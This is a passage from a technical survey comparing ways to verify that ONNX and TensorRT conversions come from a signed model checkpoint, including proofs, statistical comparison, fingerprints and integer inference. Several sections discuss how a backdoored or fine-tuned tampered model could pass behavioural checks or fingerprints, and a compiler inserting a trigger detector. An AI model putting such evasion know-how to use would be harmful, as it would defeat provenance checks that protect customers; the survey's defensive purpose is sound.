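| *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) | The accuracy of a quantised model | What happened before and during quantisation |

These proofs can stop a provider from secretly switching models after publishing a hash, but they would not expose a converter who published the hash of a tampered model.

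Some of the mathematics needed for a conversion proof already exists. Suppose a converter stores the weight 0.32 as code 3 with a scale of 0.1. To prove that it rounded correctly, it can show that

0.32 = 3 × 0.1 + 0.02

and that the remainder, 0.02, lies between −0.05 and 0.05. No other code leaves a remainder in that range. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves rounding steps in this way for values that arise while a developer fine-tunes a language model.

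Applying the same check to every weight, and tying the results to the hashes of the checkpoint and the finished file, should in principle prove that the file is a simple quantisation of the checkpoint. A format with a scale search would also need a proof of the search for each block. Proving time would still be a serious obstacle. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* cites zero-knowledge proofs of training for logistic regression, a very simple kind of model, that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself.

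Another kind of proof concerns the rules a compiler uses to rewrite graphs. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) automatically checks whether a rule is correct for arrays of every size and number of dimensions. It proved 115 of 175 rules correct from XLA, a compiler for machine-learning models.

A rule has to be checked for every number of dimensions because it can work for lists and fail for tables. In one of the paper's examples, one side of the rule takes the first half of a list and the other takes every second element. Both then set everything after the first position to zero. From (a, b, c, d), the two sides first produce (a, b) and (a, c), and both end with (a, 0). In a table, the last step sets an element to zero only if it is outside both the first row and the first column. If the table's first row is (a, b, c, d), it ends as (a, b) on one side and (a, c) on the other,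 so the rule is wrong.

TensorRight could help developers prevent conversion bugs, but its proofs cover only the rewrite rules. They don't show that a compiler implemented a rule correctly or that a particular engine came from a particular checkpoint.

### Comparing answers with a statistical guarantee

When nobody can repeat or prove a conversion, a verifier can still compare the original and converted models on the same inputs. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a way to decide how many inputs are enough. The user specifies a set of inputs, such as all small changes to one picture, and the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. The tool then draws random inputs from that set until it has enough evidence to accept or reject the converted model, or until it reaches a limit and reports the result as undecided.

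A limit of one disagreement in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 random inputs to test. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, that many inputs would have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no disagreement. A user who kept checking the results and stopped as soon as they looked good would have a higher chance of accepting a bad model. ProCerDCL avoids this by using confidence limits that remain valid however often it checks.

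Li, Zhang and colleagues ran 840 checks at this limit on models compiled with PyTorch's compiler and TensorRT. The tool accepted 817, rejected 4 and was inconclusive on 19. This is good evidence that compilation rarely changed the models' answers near the chosen inputs.

This check is poor evidence of where a model came from. An unrelated classifier could pass it by recognising the same picture just as confidently. A backdoored model could pass too, because small random changes to a picture will almost never produce the attacker's trigger. The guarantee also assumes that an input's result doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch, which isn't always true of TensorRT.

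### Fingerprints and shared ancestry

A fingerprint compares how two models work internally, which is more informative about their origin. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents one for detecting stolen language models. A language model passes each text through a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called the internal state. The fingerprint records how far each layer moves that state.

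Suppose the state has only two numbers and starts at (3, 4), which has length 5. The first layer adds (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the relative change is 1/5 = 0.2. The state is now (3.6, 4.8), with length 6. The second layer adds (2.4, −1.8), which has length 3, for a relative change of 0.5. For the second layer, the fingerprint records three numbers:

- the relative change, 0.5
- its increase over the previous layer, 0.3
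- the state's distance from its starting point, 3.16.

The method takes these measurements for 200 private prompts, adjusts them for the average at each layer and calculates the similarity between the two models. A score of 0.5 or more counts as evidence that they are related. Reordering the numbers in the state doesn't change the lengths, so a thief can't hide a model's origin by shuffling its weights.

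The researchers compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from seven families. The method correctly classified all 98 related pairs (average score 0.887) and all 672 unrelated pairs (average score 0.248). An earlier method, REEF, which compares the internal states themselves, wrongly classified every unrelated pair as related. The new results are strong, but seven families are a small sample for judging how often unrelated models would score above 0.5.

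A high score shows that a model descends from the original, but the model may have been altered since. The related pairs included models that developers had fine-tuned, merged with other models or quantised. In a separate test, six models trained further from Llama 2 7B, including one for programming and another for finance, scored close to 1 against the original. Someone converting a signed model could fine-tune it to add a backdoor and expect the result to score highly too.

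This follows from the method's purpose, since a fingerprint for detecting theft should ignore changes a thief might make, whereas a check for tampering has to detect them. The fingerprint can still expose a crude fraud. If the converter had trained an unrelated language model and named someone else's checkpoint as the source, a low score would contradict the claim.

The verifier needs access to both models' internal states, which layer merging may have removed from a TensorRT engine. The test prompts also have to stay secret from the attacker, so a developer can't publish them with the training record.

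### Loading signed weights into a stripped engine

Developers can make verification easier by using a stripped TensorRT engine, because a verifier can check its weights separately in the ONNX file. By default, a stripped engine is built with kREFIT_IDENTICAL, which optimises the engine on the assumption that the application will later load the same weights. NVIDIA recommends this setting where possible because it allows more optimisation. The more general kREFIT setting is better for verification because it leaves out all the weights and the builder can't optimise for their values. kREFIT may make the engine slower, and NVIDIA lists a known loss of speed under both settings for some FP16 and INT8 models with convolutions inside a branch or loop.

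With kREFIT, a verifier could also load several sets of random weights into both the engine and the ONNX model and compare the outputs. Matching outputs would be evidence that the compiled code uses the weights correctly, but they would not rule out code that checks the input for a trigger, like the detector that Clifford and colleagues added through a compromised compiler. No published study appears to have tested stripped engines as a way to verify a model's origin.

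### Exact integer inference

A different approach is to run the model in arithmetic that gives the same result on every processor. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, describes tritify, a program that converts a model's weights to integers once and then runs the model using only integers.

As in ordinary INT8 models, the order of addition doesn't affect the sums. Tritify also fixes the rescaling step, where Shin found that INT8 kernels can disagree. It writes each scale as a whole number m divided by a power of two, 2ᵏ. To rescale an integer c, it computes c × m / 2ᵏ and rounds to the nearest integer, with ties going away from zero. It replaces functions such as GELU with tables of integers.

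A language model with half a billion parameters produced scores with the same hash on an Apple processor and an AMD processor. The hash also stayed the same with one thread or sixteen. In another test, Karim split a model with 106 billion parameters across three computers, and the result matched a run on one computer bit for bit.

The integer version isn't equivalent to the original floating-point model. In a test with 512 positions, the two produced the same next token at 509, and the other three were near-ties. Karim doesn't claim that the integer version is faster than ordinary inference. The integer codes for the largest model take up 427 GB, about four bytes per parameter, so they save no memory over FP32.

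Exact arithmetic would make disputes about a model's answers much easier to settle. A company could run a fast version of the program, and a customer could recompute any answer with a slower, simpler version and compare the hashes. Any difference would indicate a fault, a different model or tampering. Agreement between two honest runs does not force a server to be honest about every answer, so Karim leaves a guarantee against a dishonest server to future work.

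The initial conversion to integers still needs separate evidence. The two-processor test ran identical converted weights on both processors, so it doesn't show that two people converting the same checkpoint would get the same integers. The conversion uses floating-point arithmetic, but it is simpler than most conversions. It is a good candidate for re-derivation because it needs no calibration data and divides each array by a single scale.

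### Applying the methods to ONNX and TensorRT

The methods differ in what they establish, whom the customer must trust and what they cost:

| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom the customer must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | The listed inputs produce this file | One rebuilder and the converter's software | Access to the source weights, and a repeatable conversion |
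| Attested conversion | A known program made this file from these inputs | The chip manufacturer and the converter's software | Special hardware and somewhat longer conversions |
| Cryptographic proof | A known program made this file from these inputs | The proof system and the converter's software | Thousands of times more computation |
| Behavioural comparison | The models rarely disagree on one kind of input | Whoever chooses and runs the tests | Often thousands of runs of both models |
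| Fingerprint | The models probably share an ancestor | Whoever runs the test and keeps the prompts secret | Access to internal states |
| Stripped engine | The weights loaded into the engine match the signed ones | Whoever compiled the engine, and the application that loads it | Possible loss of speed |
| Exact integer inference | These integer weights produce this answer | Whoever converted the weights, unless someone repeats that step | No gain in speed, and large files |

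Few of these methods have published tests on the two conversions in this example. In the next table, "demonstrated" means someone has tested the method on that conversion, and "inferred" means the conclusion follows from documentation or tests on other software.

| Method | PyTorch to ONNX | ONNX to TensorRT |
|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | Inferred: should work with the same software and settings, but may require comparing contents instead of file hashes | Inferred: an ordinary rebuild will often differ, and a saved timing cache may not be enough |
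| Attested conversion | Inferred: should work, since the export can run on an ordinary processor | Inferred: should work without a repeatable build, but needs protection for the GPU |
| Cryptographic proof | Inferred: impractical at present | Inferred: impractical at present, and the builder's GPU timings add a further difficulty |
| Behavioural comparison | Demonstrated, for example in Rane's tests with ONNX Runtime | Demonstrated by Rane and with ProCerDCL, in both cases against the PyTorch model |
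| Fingerprint | Inferred: possible for a language model if the graph exposes its internal states | Inferred: difficult, because the builder may merge the layers |
| Stripped engine | Does not apply | Inferred: NVIDIA documents how to load the weights, but not a test of this use |
| Exact integer inference | Replaces this conversion; demonstrated only in Karim's own software | Replaces this conversion; demonstrated only in Karim's own software |

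Islam exported the robot model to ONNX twice and got the same hash both times, which is limited direct evidence that ONNX exports can be repeatable. NVIDIA documents that TensorRT builds can vary, so attestation looks more promising than re-derivation for TensorRT, if the hardware can protect the whole build.

A customer could use a different method for each conversion. In the example with three hashes, a rebuilder could export checkpoint 3f9a again and confirm that the weights and operations match those in b61c. The company that builds the engine could then supply an attestation that lists b61c as the input and 52e7 as the output. Both pieces of evidence must refer to the same ONNX file. If the attestation listed 8d04 as the input, both could be valid and the engine could still come from a different model.

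The application must also check that the engine's hash is 52e7 immediately before loading it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* warns that an attacker may replace a model's weights after the hardware has measured them. If the engine allows refitting, the customer also needs evidence that nobody has changed its weights since it was loaded.
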